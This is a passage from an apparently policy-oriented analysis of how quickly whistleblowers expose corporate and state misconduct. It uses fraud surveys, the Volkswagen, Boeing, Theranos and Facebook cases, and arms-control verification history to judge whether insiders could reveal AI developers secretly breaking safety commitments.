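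There are good reasons not to apply that 72% to a secret training run. The survey groups serious crimes with lesser breaches of workplace rules, and telling one's boss can count as a report. In ACFE's cases, whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often went to their direct supervisor (32%). A supervisor can deal with a false expense claim, but may well have ordered a forbidden training run. The model also requires that the witness convince someone, which the survey did not ask about. If the 72% did apply, each witness would have about a 10% chance of reporting in a given month, twenty times the rate in the model, and very few such runs would stay secret.

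Other surveys give quite different numbers. The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024) describes one by the Institute of Business Ethics and the Compliance Institute, in which only 25% of more than 12,000 employees in 16 countries had been aware of misconduct in the past year. People probably recall more misconduct when shown a list of 26 examples than when asked a general question. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), based on 1.2 million employee responses from 98 companies, reports that half of witnesses stay silent, nearly twice ECI's 28%. Ethisphere sells ethics assessments to companies, so its sample may not be typical. Because estimates for ordinary misconduct vary this much, applying any one of them to frontier developers would be rash.

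EY's *Global Integrity Report*, a survey by the accounting and consulting firm, found that 43% of board members had kept a concern about misconduct to themselves in the previous two years, compared with 19% of employees. Directors may simply hear about more problems, but the result should still worry anyone who relies on the board committees that the White House Accord calls for.

The retaliation figures differ because they cover different groups of people. ECI's 46% covers everyone who reported anything and relies on their own perception, whereas the 82% in the class-action study covers named individuals who brought down a share price. An AI employee who publicly accuses a developer of breaking a safety promise is more like the second group. ECI's earlier surveys found that retaliation usually begins within three weeks of a report, so an employee who reports would have little time to find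 another job before it starts.

### Whether the risk of a report deters

To measure how much fraud the risk of being reported prevents, economists look for an event that raised that risk more at some companies than at others, and compare the two groups' behavior before and after it.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the SEC's whistleblower reward program. Several US states already had laws that paid whistleblowers for exposing fraud against the state, and these could apply to a company if a state pension fund held its shares. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) uses companies already exposed to these state laws as the comparison group, since the federal rewards added less to their existing risk. It estimates that the Act reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud at newly exposed companies by 12–22% relative to the comparison group.

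That is probably the best single estimate of deterrence, and it is modest, since about four fifths of the fraud still took place. The true effect could be larger, because the comparison group may also have responded to the federal rewards. The design cannot separate the effect of the rewards from that of the stronger protection against retaliation in the same law. Hidden fraud is also a problem, since researchers see only what shows up in accounts or enforcement records.

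Exposing one organization can also frighten people at others. In 2008, news broke that German authorities had bought customer data taken from a bank in Liechtenstein. Johannesen and Stolper (2021), in *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing*, found that the leak lowered the share prices of banks known for helping customers evade tax, and that deposits in tax havens fell. Most of these depositors banked elsewhere, so they were reacting to the discovery that such a leak was possible. Later leaks had similar but smaller effects. The financial crisis of the same year makes the evidence a little less clear, because it gave people other reasons to move their money.

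The first time an AI developer is exposed for secretly breaking a shared safety commitment might likewise deter other developers more than any later exposure. But a tax evader named on a leaked list faces a tax bill and perhaps prosecution. If the first developer caught faces only bad publicity, its rivals could conclude that they can break the commitment without serious consequences.

*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) examines companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints with the US Labor Department under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. After the complaints, these companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies, and the difference lasted at least two years. Some of the improvement might have come anyway, because an employee is most likely to complain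 when a company's conduct is at its worst. The result also concerns conduct after a complaint, and a rival's later improvement is of limited help to a developer that has already fallen behind because the rival secretly broke a promise.

To show that the threat of retaliation keeps witnesses quiet, a study needs something that changes how much they would lose without changing how companies behave. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, used increases in state unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less painful. When benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the federal regulator. This is fairly convincing evidence about willingness to report, but it doesn't show how many accidents the extra complaints prevented. Unemployment benefits are also unlikely to sway AI engineers who stand to lose millions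 of dollars in shares.

Internal reports seem to help companies. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, obtained records of more than a million reports from a company that runs hotlines for other firms. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less in settlements over the next three years. The hotline may account for only part of this difference, because staff who trust their managers may both use it more and work at firms with less to hide. Even so, the correlation is one more reason not to treat a lack of complaints as a sign of good conduct. A rival that wants reassurance about a developer's compliance might do better to ask how many internal reports the developer received and what it did about them.

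### The SEC's reward program

The newest figures on paid reporting come from the SEC, which made 65 awards totaling more than $158 million in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). The year before, 48 people received just over $60 million. In fiscal 2024, 47 people received over $255 million, and about $98 million of it went to two of them, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Awards Over $60 Million to Whistleblowers*.

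Wang (2026) calculated in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* that nearly 90% of the year's award money had gone to three people by August 2026. With payments this uneven, the average award means little. Someone deciding whether to risk a career by reporting has a small chance of a very large award.

A whistleblower's chance of receiving an award from the SEC is small. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 tips, although two individuals sent some 12,000 of them. The SEC denied awards to 275 people that year, and about one in seven of those who got a final decision received an award. One whistleblower substantially advanced an investigation and saved the staff a great deal of time, but received no payment because the SEC had not collected any money from the wrongdoers when it decided the claim.

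The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower waited unreasonably long to report, a rule that bears directly on the detection lag. It did so eight times in fiscal 2025. It also reduced four awards because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. A reward for exposing a broken AI commitment would need a similar rule about delay. Penalizing participants is more questionable there, since they may be the main witnesses.

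The SEC can pay on this scale because it collects large sums from offenders, whose payments finance the entire award fund. In fiscal 2026 it filed 348 enforcement actions and obtained orders for $1.095 billion (SEC, 2026). Whistleblowers qualify for an award only when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million.

### From fraud to broken promises

Most of these studies measure reports about plainly illegal conduct. When an employee reports an accounting fraud, a regulator can demand documents, courts can impose fines, and the people responsible may go to prison. The estimated drop of 12–22% is therefore the effect of a higher chance of exposure combined with heavy penalties. The same rise in the chance of exposure would probably deter fewer breaches of a voluntary promise, for which the penalty is mostly embarrassment.

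Fraud also leaves false entries, such as invented revenue, in a company's accounts. Auditors examine those accounts every year, and an employee can point to the false entries. A skipped safety test leaves no such entry, and there is not yet a profession of safety auditors with agreed standards to notice the omission.

Shareholders who lose money to a fraud can sue, and their lawyers have an incentive to pursue what a whistleblower exposed. In the class-action study, share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the exposure. But a developer caught secretly training a more powerful model than its commitments allowed might see its share price rise. Competitors that kept their word would have lost ground and the public would have borne a risk, though neither would necessarily have a claim in court. The case might not appear in data like these, which start from shareholder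 lawsuits.

False statements to investors are the main exception. In the 1990s the auction house Sotheby's fixed prices with its rival Christie's, and shareholders later sued Sotheby's for failing to disclose that much of its revenue depended on the arrangement. A listed AI developer that falsely told investors it tested every model before release could face a similar suit. An employee's report might then qualify for an SEC reward, and the statistics on fraud would apply much more directly. If the developer skipped the same test but had told investors nothing about it, the employee would have far less to report to the SEC.

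The findings about witnesses probably apply better to AI safety commitments than the findings about companies do. Employees speak up more when they have less to lose from being fired, and that should hold even if the promise they saw broken was never legally binding. A fund that replaced a whistleblower's lost pay and shares would not have to wait for a fine, but it would need to be very large to cover senior staff at a frontier developer.

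## Four corporate cases reconstructed: Volkswagen, Boeing, Theranos and Facebook

Fraud statistics give total durations, such as the median of 23 months for frauds by executives, but they don't show what witnesses did in that time. For individual cases, court records and official investigations can be used to date each step. Five dates matter most: when the misconduct began, when an insider first knew of the problem, when an insider first objected internally, when the problem first became known to an outsider who could act on it, and when the company first faced a consequence.

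### Volkswagen

In 2006 engineers at Volkswagen began designing a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take effect. They could not build an engine that met the limits and would still sell. They therefore wrote software that recognized the standard emissions test, as the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* recounts. The software ran the car's emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

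The first people to know about Volkswagen's deception were those who carried it out. One engineer admitted in his plea agreement that he and others designed the software to cheat, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty*. The charges against the company, in the Justice Department's *United States v. Volkswagen*, date the start of the deception to about May 2006.

The charging documents describe an undated meeting at which employees argued about the direction of the project. The senior engine developer who chaired it allegedly let the work continue, knowing that the cars could pass only with the software. The meeting must have taken place before the first of the cars went on sale, for the 2009 model year.

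In July 2012 engineers began to suspect that cars were spending too much time in test mode, which strained the exhaust system and broke parts. They explained the software to two supervisors, who, according to the indictment, encouraged them to keep hiding it. The engineers then refined the cheat so that it also used the steering wheel's angle to recognize a test. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars already on the road and told customers that the update improved durability.

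In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements showing that Volkswagen cars emitted far more pollution on the road than in the laboratory. A nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, had commissioned the study. No insider had yet alerted a regulator. Anyone with the same portable equipment could repeat the measurements, so the finding didn't depend on trusting a witness. But the measurements didn't show what caused the discrepancy, and for about 18 months Volkswagen gave regulators innocent technical explanations for it.

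An employee eventually told California regulators about the software in August 2015, against his supervisors' instructions, according to the facts Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement. The company formally confessed in September, the same month the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publicly accused it. By then Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. It later pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice, and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty (the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*). The obstruction charge was for destroying documents, so a witness who came forward late might have had less evidence to support their account.

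Volkswagen's engineers kept quiet for much longer than the disclosure model predicts. US prosecutors had charged seven people by January 2017. Even if only seven people had known from the beginning, and each had the model's 0.5% monthly chance of making a credible report, the chance of exposure by March 2014 would have been about 96%. People who take part in a breach probably report it much less often than the model assumes. To report it, they would have to confess to a crime, and at Volkswagen their supervisors had approved it.

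### Boeing

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty sensor data set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

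The written warnings began six years before the first crash. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, gives the dates:

- In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds.
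- In June 2013 employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact".
- In December 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.
- In June 2016 an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, although he added that a pilot fighting the system could end up with the aircraft badly out of trim. This happened on both flights that crashed.

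These employees saw the hazard but didn't all recognize it as one. In the model's terms, Boeing had many people who knew a relevant fact but far fewer witnesses. One employee who asked about faulty sensor data in 2016 was wrongly told that MCAS would shut down immediately.

The clearest evidence of deception concerns pilot training. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to need only a short computer course before flying the MAX, because simulator sessions would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provisionally agreed in August 2016, believing that MCAS worked only in a rare high-speed maneuver. By then Boeing had extended MCAS to nearly the whole speed range and had told the FAA staff who certified the aircraft's design, but not the separate FAA group that decided on training.

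On 15 November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot noticed the change in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that nobody had told them. In its 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that the two men then deliberately kept the information from the training group. The chief pilot's lawyer said that the simulator was malfunctioning and that his client had not lied, and a jury acquitted the pilot of fraud in 2022. Boeing's admission therefore shows what the company accepted but does not establish the pilot's guilt.

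The messages also suggest why he might have kept quiet. Two years earlier he had written that if Boeing lost the cheaper training level, he would personally take the blame for costing the company tens of millions of dollars. His colleague complained in the 2016 exchange that the test pilots had kept them "out of the loop".

Some Boeing employees had the job of looking after the regulator's interests. The FAA delegates part of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, called authorized representatives. Four of them at Boeing knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The employee who asked about the single sensor in 2015 was also an authorized representative. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A formal duty to a regulator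 evidently has little effect while the employer still decides on pay and promotion. This is a reason for embedded evaluators at AI developers to have a different employer.

Another insider, Ed Pierson, was a senior supervisor at the factory that built the MAX. In June 2018 he wrote to its general manager that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. He wanted to halt the line because schedule pressure was harming quality. He got a meeting five weeks later. By his account, when he said he had seen such halts in the military, he was told that the military was not a profit-making organization. His warning was about production rather than MCAS, so acting on it might not have prevented the crashes.

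The FAA's training group learned what MCAS could do only after the first crash, on 29 October 2018. The MAX was still flying when the second crash came on 10 March 2019. The FAA grounded it three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

Boeing gave the pilots' messages to criminal investigators at the Justice Department in February 2019, before the second crash, but not to the FAA's parent department until October, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Explosive text messages reveal Boeing knew of MCAS aggression in 2016* (2019). The head of the FAA demanded an immediate explanation for the delay. Boeing had held the messages back because the criminal inquiry concerned its dealings with the FAA, as Fortune (2019) also reported. The messages were convincing because the people responsible had written them at the time, without expecting others to read them. But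 no whistleblower had passed them on, and they became evidence only because prosecutors were already investigating.

Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay just over $2.5 billion. The Justice Department later determined that the company had broken that agreement by failing to build an adequate compliance program.

### Theranos

Theranos, a California start-up, claimed to run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and its president, Ramesh Balwani, misled investors from about 2010. The danger to patients began in September 2013, when the company started testing customers of the pharmacy chain Walgreens.

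Theranos staff objected before the first patient arrived. By the launch date, the company had not validated any test for patients on its own device, according to the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), and several scientists resigned over it. Holmes replied that she had made a promise to the customer. Walgreens had made its next payment conditional on the launch.

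Erika Cheung, who ran patient samples from October 2013 to April 2014, saw the device fail its quality checks at alarming rates. A colleague, Tyler Shultz, emailed Holmes on 11 April 2014 to complain that the company had doctored research and ignored failed checks. KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos* (2016) reports that Holmes forwarded the message to Balwani, who belittled Shultz's grasp of basic mathematics. The laboratory's director, Adam Rosendorff, also raised concerns and resigned that November. Judge Nguyen (2025), in *United States of America v. Elizabeth A. Holmes*, wrote that employees told Holmes and Balwani about the problems as they arose, and that the two executives dismissed them or shifted the blame.

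Tyler Shultz could also reach the board, because his grandfather, former secretary of state George Shultz, was a director. Tyler asked him to lead the other directors in holding Holmes accountable (NPR, 2022). George replied that Holmes had assured him the company exceeded all regulatory standards, as Tyler recalls in Allyn (2022), *Theranos whistleblower welcomes the guilty verdict against Elizabeth Holmes*. A board committee of the kind the White House Accord requires would also have to decide whether to believe a junior employee or a chief executive.

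In 2014 Shultz also emailed an anonymous complaint to the New York officials who ran a program for checking laboratories' accuracy (Longreads' *Theranos Whistleblower Shook the Company and His Family*, 2016). This was the first report to an outsider able to act, but federal inspectors did not arrive until the second half of 2015. In the meantime Shultz, Cheung and Rosendorff became sources for John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*. In September 2015 a former employee told the federal laboratory regulator that managers had ordered staff to keep testing patients on the flawed devices, according to Reuters' *U.S. health regulators probe Theranos complaints* (2015). Carreyrou's article appeared on 15 October.

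By May 2015, five months before publication, Balwani had named all three sources in text messages to Holmes. Identifying them was probably not difficult, since few people had seen the failures and complained. Theranos threatened them with lawsuits. It accused Shultz of leaking trade secrets, pressed him to name others and hired private investigators to follow him. His parents urged him to sign whatever the company wanted and move on with his life, he said in Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story*. He and his family spent more than $400,000 on lawyers, KQED reports, and an employee without that much money might well have signed.

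Theranos had meanwhile reduced the number of people in a position to object. It replaced Rosendorff with Balwani's dermatologist, who visited the laboratory twice and worked for the company for about ten hours that year. Prosecutors wrote that Holmes also misled regulators in 2013 by having them led through the building on a route that passed only other manufacturers' machines. An AI developer could mislead an external evaluator in the same way.

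The whistleblowers had simple evidence: the device failed routine checks, and the company recorded the failures. Holmes later argued that Cheung's testimony about this was improper expert opinion, but the appeals court disagreed, reasoning that a layperson could reach such a conclusion (CBS News). The inspectors also confirmed the problem. In January 2016 their agency told Theranos that its practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient safety" (Fortune 2016), and in March it proposed sanctions. Holmes conceded at her trial that the inspection report had vindicated the concerns about quality control that Cheung and Shultz had raised two years earlier.

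Patients had already received false results. One woman was wrongly told that she had HIV, and another that she would miscarry a healthy pregnancy. Yet the jury acquitted Holmes on the patient-related charges it decided and convicted her only of defrauding investors. This fits the pattern in the fraud studies, where the law gives investors better remedies than the people who bear the risk.

### Facebook

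Of the four cases, Facebook (now Meta) is the closest to a broken public promise, because much of what its staff knew concerned conduct that no law clearly forbade. Frances Haugen joined the company in 2019 as a product manager working on misinformation. In December 2020 Facebook dissolved her unit and moved its members to other teams. She copied thousands of pages of internal documents, left in May 2021, and gave them to the *Wall Street Journal* and the SEC. The newspaper began publishing its Facebook Files series on 13 September 2021.

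One set of documents concerned XCheck, a program that shielded millions of prominent users from normal enforcement of Facebook's rules. The company had said publicly that the same rules applied to everyone. An internal review in 2019 had criticized the program and pointed out this contradiction. In 2021 Facebook nevertheless told its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its content decisions, that the program affected only a small number of decisions.

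Other documents described research on Instagram, which Facebook owns. About a third of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook's researchers had presented findings like this since 2019. In March 2021 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that research showed social apps could benefit mental health.

Few of Facebook's insiders kept silent as Volkswagen's had. Researchers wrote up what they found, and colleagues discussed it on internal forums that much of the staff could read. They had used the proper channels, and management had heard them and decided otherwise. An employee who wanted to go further had no obvious offense to report. Haugen's lawyers therefore argued that Facebook had misled its investors, which brought the matter under the SEC's authority.

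Her disclosure was credible because readers could compare the company's own slides with its public statements. Facebook objected that the studies were small and relied on teenagers' self-reports, and that more teenagers found Instagram helpful than harmful on most of the problems covered. This is a fair objection to any claim that the documents prove Instagram caused harm, but a weaker defense of what the company had said and left out. If Instagram did harm teenagers, it had done so for years before the documents came out.

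Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram two weeks after the series began. It also responded by restricting access to some of the internal discussions from which Haugen had copied.

### The lags compared

The table sets the five dates side by side and adds the detection lag for each company.

| Company | Conduct starts | First insider knowledge | First internal objection | First disclosure to someone able to act | First consequence | Detection lag |
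|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | May 2006 | 2006 | By 2008 | March 2014 (road tests); August 2015 (employee) | September 2015 (EPA accusation) | 94 months; 111 months |
| Boeing | June 2013 | November 2012 | December 2015 | After the crash of October 2018 | March 2019 (grounding) | About 65 months |
| Theranos | September 2013 | Mid-2013 | Mid-2013 | 2014 (New York); September 2015 (federal regulator) | January 2016 (jeopardy notice) | 4–15 months; 24 months |
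| Facebook | By 2019 | By 2019 | 2019 | September 2021 | September 2021 (product paused) | At least 20 months |

Several of these dates are debatable. Boeing's conduct starts here with the plan to play down MCAS. Counting instead from November 2016, when the deception it admitted began, would cut the lag to about 24 months. Counting from the first lies to Theranos's investors in 2010 would add more than three years to its lag. For Facebook, only six months passed between Zuckerberg's statement to Congress and the publication of the documents.

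By any count, most of the delay came after someone inside the company had objected. At Volkswagen, at least five years passed between the argument over the project and the road tests. At Boeing, almost three years passed between the question about the sensor and the first crash. The objections went to managers who wanted the project to continue, and went no further. The staff warnings about test supervision at OpenAI seem to have gone no further either.

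Disclosure did not always bring quick action either. Regulators took about a year and a half to trace Volkswagen's emissions figures to its software, and Boeing's 737 MAX kept flying for more than four months after the FAA's training group learned about MCAS. Facebook reacted within two weeks to documents that the public could read for itself.

These four cases can show how a warning gets lost, but not how often that happens. They are famous because they caused great harm, partly because the conduct lasted so long, so their average lag would not be a reliable estimate of the typical lag. As in the fraud data, cases in which an early warning worked are missing.

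With that caution, the lags look very long compared with the time an AI developer needs to train and release a model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported pre-training its V3 model in less than two months in 2024. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Release decisions can be much faster. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra three days after it paused training. A developer that secretly trained a forbidden model in two months, then took as long as OpenAI did with GPT-4 to release it, could use the model for its own research after two months and have it on the market after nine. In the table, only the lag before Shultz's complaint to New York might fit within nine months, and that complaint brought no inspection for at least half a year.

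Employees objected much earlier. Volkswagen's staff argued about the project before the first car went on sale, a Boeing employee asked about the single sensor 15 months before the FAA certified the MAX, and scientists at Theranos resigned before the first patient gave blood. If staff had been able to send these objections directly to an outsider with the power to delay the products, the outsider would have learned enough to start asking questions. Before a decision to release an AI system, the external evaluator could ask each member of the testing team whether they wanted more time and, if so, who refused it.

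## Arms control: citizens and scientists as reporters of treaty violations

Asking staff what they know, instead of waiting for one of them to come forward, is an old proposal in arms control. In the late 1950s, American researchers were looking for a way to police disarmament between governments that did not trust each other. Several suggested that a treaty should oblige ordinary people to report violations by their own country. Relying on citizens, scientists and workers in this way later became known as societal verification. No major arms control treaty seems to have imposed such a duty, but insiders have exposed several secret weapons programs. The dates of those disclosures show how long a program can last when many people work on it.

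### Inspection by the people

Lewis Bohn of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US military, set out the idea in a 1956 memorandum. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) described the approach as looking for violations "in people, not in places". Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, had independently reached a similar view.

Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, started from the labor that cheating would take. He estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the earth's larger land areas, and that building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of work. Inspectors might overlook a camouflaged factory or a hidden stockpile, but the cheating government would still need the workers, and Melman thought a single defector would be enough to reveal the project. He therefore wanted the treaty to make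 reporting a duty. The inspectors would tell the public what suspicious work looks like, such as machining parts to the extreme precision missile gyroscopes need. Citizens would report by mail, and the inspectors would keep mailing themselves test letters to check that nobody was intercepting the reports.

In *World Peace Through World Law*, the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted a clause for a revised UN Charter under which anyone with information about a violation "shall immediately report" it to a UN inspection service. The UN would offer rewards to informants and asylum to them and their families, and no nation could penalize them for reporting. Bohn wanted to go further and make it a crime in every participating country to keep a violation secret.

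The best-known advocate of these ideas was Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the wartime project to build the atomic bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize. Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, argued that technical methods that are 90–95% effective are good enough for conventional weapons but not for a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, because a state that hid even a few warheads could blackmail the rest. The treaty and national law would therefore give citizens both a right and a duty to report violations, so that telling an international body about a national secret would no longer be treason. Scientists would also form watchdog organizations and keep a register of colleagues with relevant skills. If several specialists changed jobs and stopped publishing, that would be a clue even if none of them reported anything.

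More recent work relies less on informants. *Redefining Societal Verification*, a report from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explores what analysts could learn from social media, large data sets and commercial satellite images. Analysts might find an undeclared data center this way, but they would be unlikely to detect a skipped safety test.

### Promises to report and promises to refuse

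In March 1958, pollsters working for Melman's study asked people in six countries what they would do if they knew that someone in their country was secretly making forbidden weapons. The share who said they would tell an international inspection office ranged from 50% in Britain to 83% in Japan, and was 80% in the United States. Scientists and engineers were more willing than everyone else (84% against 69%), which is encouraging because they would be the most likely to know about violations. Melman conceded that fewer people might act than said they would. Portnoy (1971) pointed out in *Arms Control Procedure* that the question asked about "someone", so it is unclear how many respondents realized that this could mean their own government.

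Scientists have also made written promises, but mostly to refuse certain work rather than to report violations. In 1985 and 1986 several thousand American academics pledged not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's missile defense program. In 1995 Student Pugwash USA, a group linked to the disarmament movement that Rotblat helped to found, launched a pledge whose signatories promise not to use their education to harm people or the environment. Neither pledge commits its signatories to report violations. Rotblat said in his 1995 Nobel lecture that whistleblowing should become part of scientists' ethos, but this was an appeal rather than a written pledge.

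There is no well-known case of one of these pledges leading to a report of a treaty violation. This is unsurprising, because a scientist who refuses weapons work is not in the laboratory to see violations. The pledges may even have made secret programs slightly less likely to be exposed, by leaving the work to people with fewer doubts about it.

### Secrets that many people kept

The Soviet germ-weapons program is the hardest case for Rotblat's argument. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, came into force in March 1975. The Soviet Union had joined it but secretly developed the weapons through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France and described the program to British intelligence. By then the violation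 had lasted fourteen and a half years. Western governments had been suspicious since 1979, when an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists accepted that explanation.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and put its peak workforce at about 30,000. If the workforce averaged half that between 1975 and 1989, one senior insider came forward in more than 200,000 person-years. That is about five per million staff a year, close to the lowest leak rates that Grimes estimated from other secrets. Most of the staff probably did not know the organization's overall purpose. But even if only one in a hundred did, the rate among them was below 0.05% a year, whereas the disclosure model assumed 0.5% a month.

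Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard*, helps explain why Soviet bioweapons scientists kept silent. He believed that the United States also had a secret biological weapons program and that the Soviet Union was only keeping up. In December 1991 he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation, saw no sign of such a program, and resigned soon afterward. Employees of an AI developer who assume that rivals are cheating have the same excuse for keeping quiet. Credible evidence that rivals are complying might encourage some of these employees to report violations.

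Pasechnik's disclosure did not end the program quickly. Britain and the United States kept his account out of the newspapers and pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private. Western experts visited several of the institutes in January 1991, but their hosts denied that the work was offensive. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, more than two years after Pasechnik described it. Pasechnik and Alibek were safe because they had left the country.

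Vil Mirzayanov spoke out while still in Russia. He was a chemist at the Moscow institute that had been working since the early 1970s on the nerve agents now called Novichok. His job was to make sure no detectable traces escaped, which gave him an unusually broad view of the work. An article he published in October 1991 attracted little notice. After he and a colleague published another in September 1992, the authorities arrested him and charged him with disclosing state secrets. They dropped the case in March 1994.

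Mirzayanov revealed the program before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, so there was not yet a treaty for it to violate. He feared that Russia would sign the treaty and keep the new agents, which were missing from its lists of chemicals to monitor. Member states did not add Novichok agents to the lists until 2019, the year after attackers used one in Salisbury, England. An employee who warns of a gap in the wording of a safety commitment could have just as little effect.

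Mordechai Vanunu received the harshest punishment. He worked for nine years as a technician at Dimona, Israel's nuclear site, and secretly photographed the underground plant that separated plutonium for weapons. The *Sunday Times* published his account on 5 October 1986, when the plant had been running for about twenty years. The newspaper reported that about 150 of Dimona's 2,700 employees had access to the plant. If 150 people had access throughout those years, one person spoke out in about 3,000 person-years, a rate of about 0.03% per person per year. Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome and abducted him before the story appeared. A court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

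Israel never joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, so Vanunu did not expose a treaty violation, and a duty like the one Rotblat proposed would not have covered him. American intelligence had concluded by 1974 that Israel had built nuclear weapons. The public therefore learned more from his photographs than governments did, and Israel kept its weapons.

In Germany between the world wars, journalists went to prison for exposing real violations of the Treaty of Versailles. The treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbade an air force, and the army secretly evaded these limits. Tscheu (2026), in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*, examines the treason trials of journalists who wrote about this. In 1923 the supreme court sentenced Walter Oehme to a year in prison for attempted treason, even though it declared his reports untrue. It reasoned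 that the treaty bound states and not their citizens, who owed loyalty to their own country. In 1931 the court sentenced Carl von Ossietzky and Walter Kreiser to 18 months each for an article about a secret air force.

There were fewer trials than critics at the time believed. The supreme court convicted journalists of treason in only eleven cases, and prosecutors dropped many others, often because the Foreign Office wanted no publicity. Ludwig Ebermayer, the chief prosecutor, had warned in 1922 that prosecuting someone for revealing a hidden weapons store could do more damage than the revelation, because it would suggest that the government wanted the store hidden. Similarly, an AI developer that sues an employee for reporting a breach risks suggesting to its rivals that it wanted the breach hidden.

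### Loyalty, surveillance and false alarms

Many people consider it disloyal to report their own country to outsiders. Melman's study gives two examples of how strong this feeling can be. In Germany after the Treaty of Versailles, the public widely regarded helping the Allied inspectors as betrayal. In British-ruled Palestine, the authorities found at most 1% of the weapons that the Jewish underground made or smuggled in, and the underground's leaders knew of no proven informer in their ranks.

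Rotblat replied that people had already extended their loyalty from the family to the nation, and could extend it again to humanity. He expected scientists to lead the way because they were used to working across borders. Portnoy made a less demanding argument, that people will report violations if they think the treaty is good for their country. He cited a study of treaties between the world wars, which found that countries often violated terms imposed on them but seldom violated terms they had negotiated freely. This finding is encouraging for the AI commitments, which the companies made voluntarily. It is less encouraging about employees who think their company made a mistake by signing.

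Surveillance is a harder objection to answer. Melman accepted that a government that ruled by terror could stop its people from disclosing anything. Portnoy doubted that an international body could deliver a reward, or guarantee an informant's right to leave, against the will of a hostile government. He hoped that suppression would be detectable, since missing test letters or a frightened witness would be evidence of a violation. In September 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would let his whole population act as inspectors. Khrushchev replied that he would sign such a proposal at any time, but nothing came of it.

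The physicist Leo Szilard discussed the idea with Khrushchev the following month and came away unsure that it could work in the Soviet Union. Citizens there might not believe that any agency had acted against the government's orders, which was the pretext that would make reporting patriotic. Szilard (1961), in *On Disarmament*, therefore proposed a game in which a government would deliberately hide some of its own bombs:

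1. Committees of three to seven people each hide a bomb or rocket, and receive a yearly bonus equal to their salary for as long as it stays hidden. They may lie and threaten to protect the secret.
2. The government gives an international commission sealed envelopes. Some describe where a bomb is and how the committee hid it, and others contain a blank sheet.
3. Citizens who find a bomb collect a large reward, and the government identifies the envelope that describes it.
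4. Other countries open a random sample of the envelopes from time to time, to estimate how many bombs are still hidden and how long one is likely to stay hidden.

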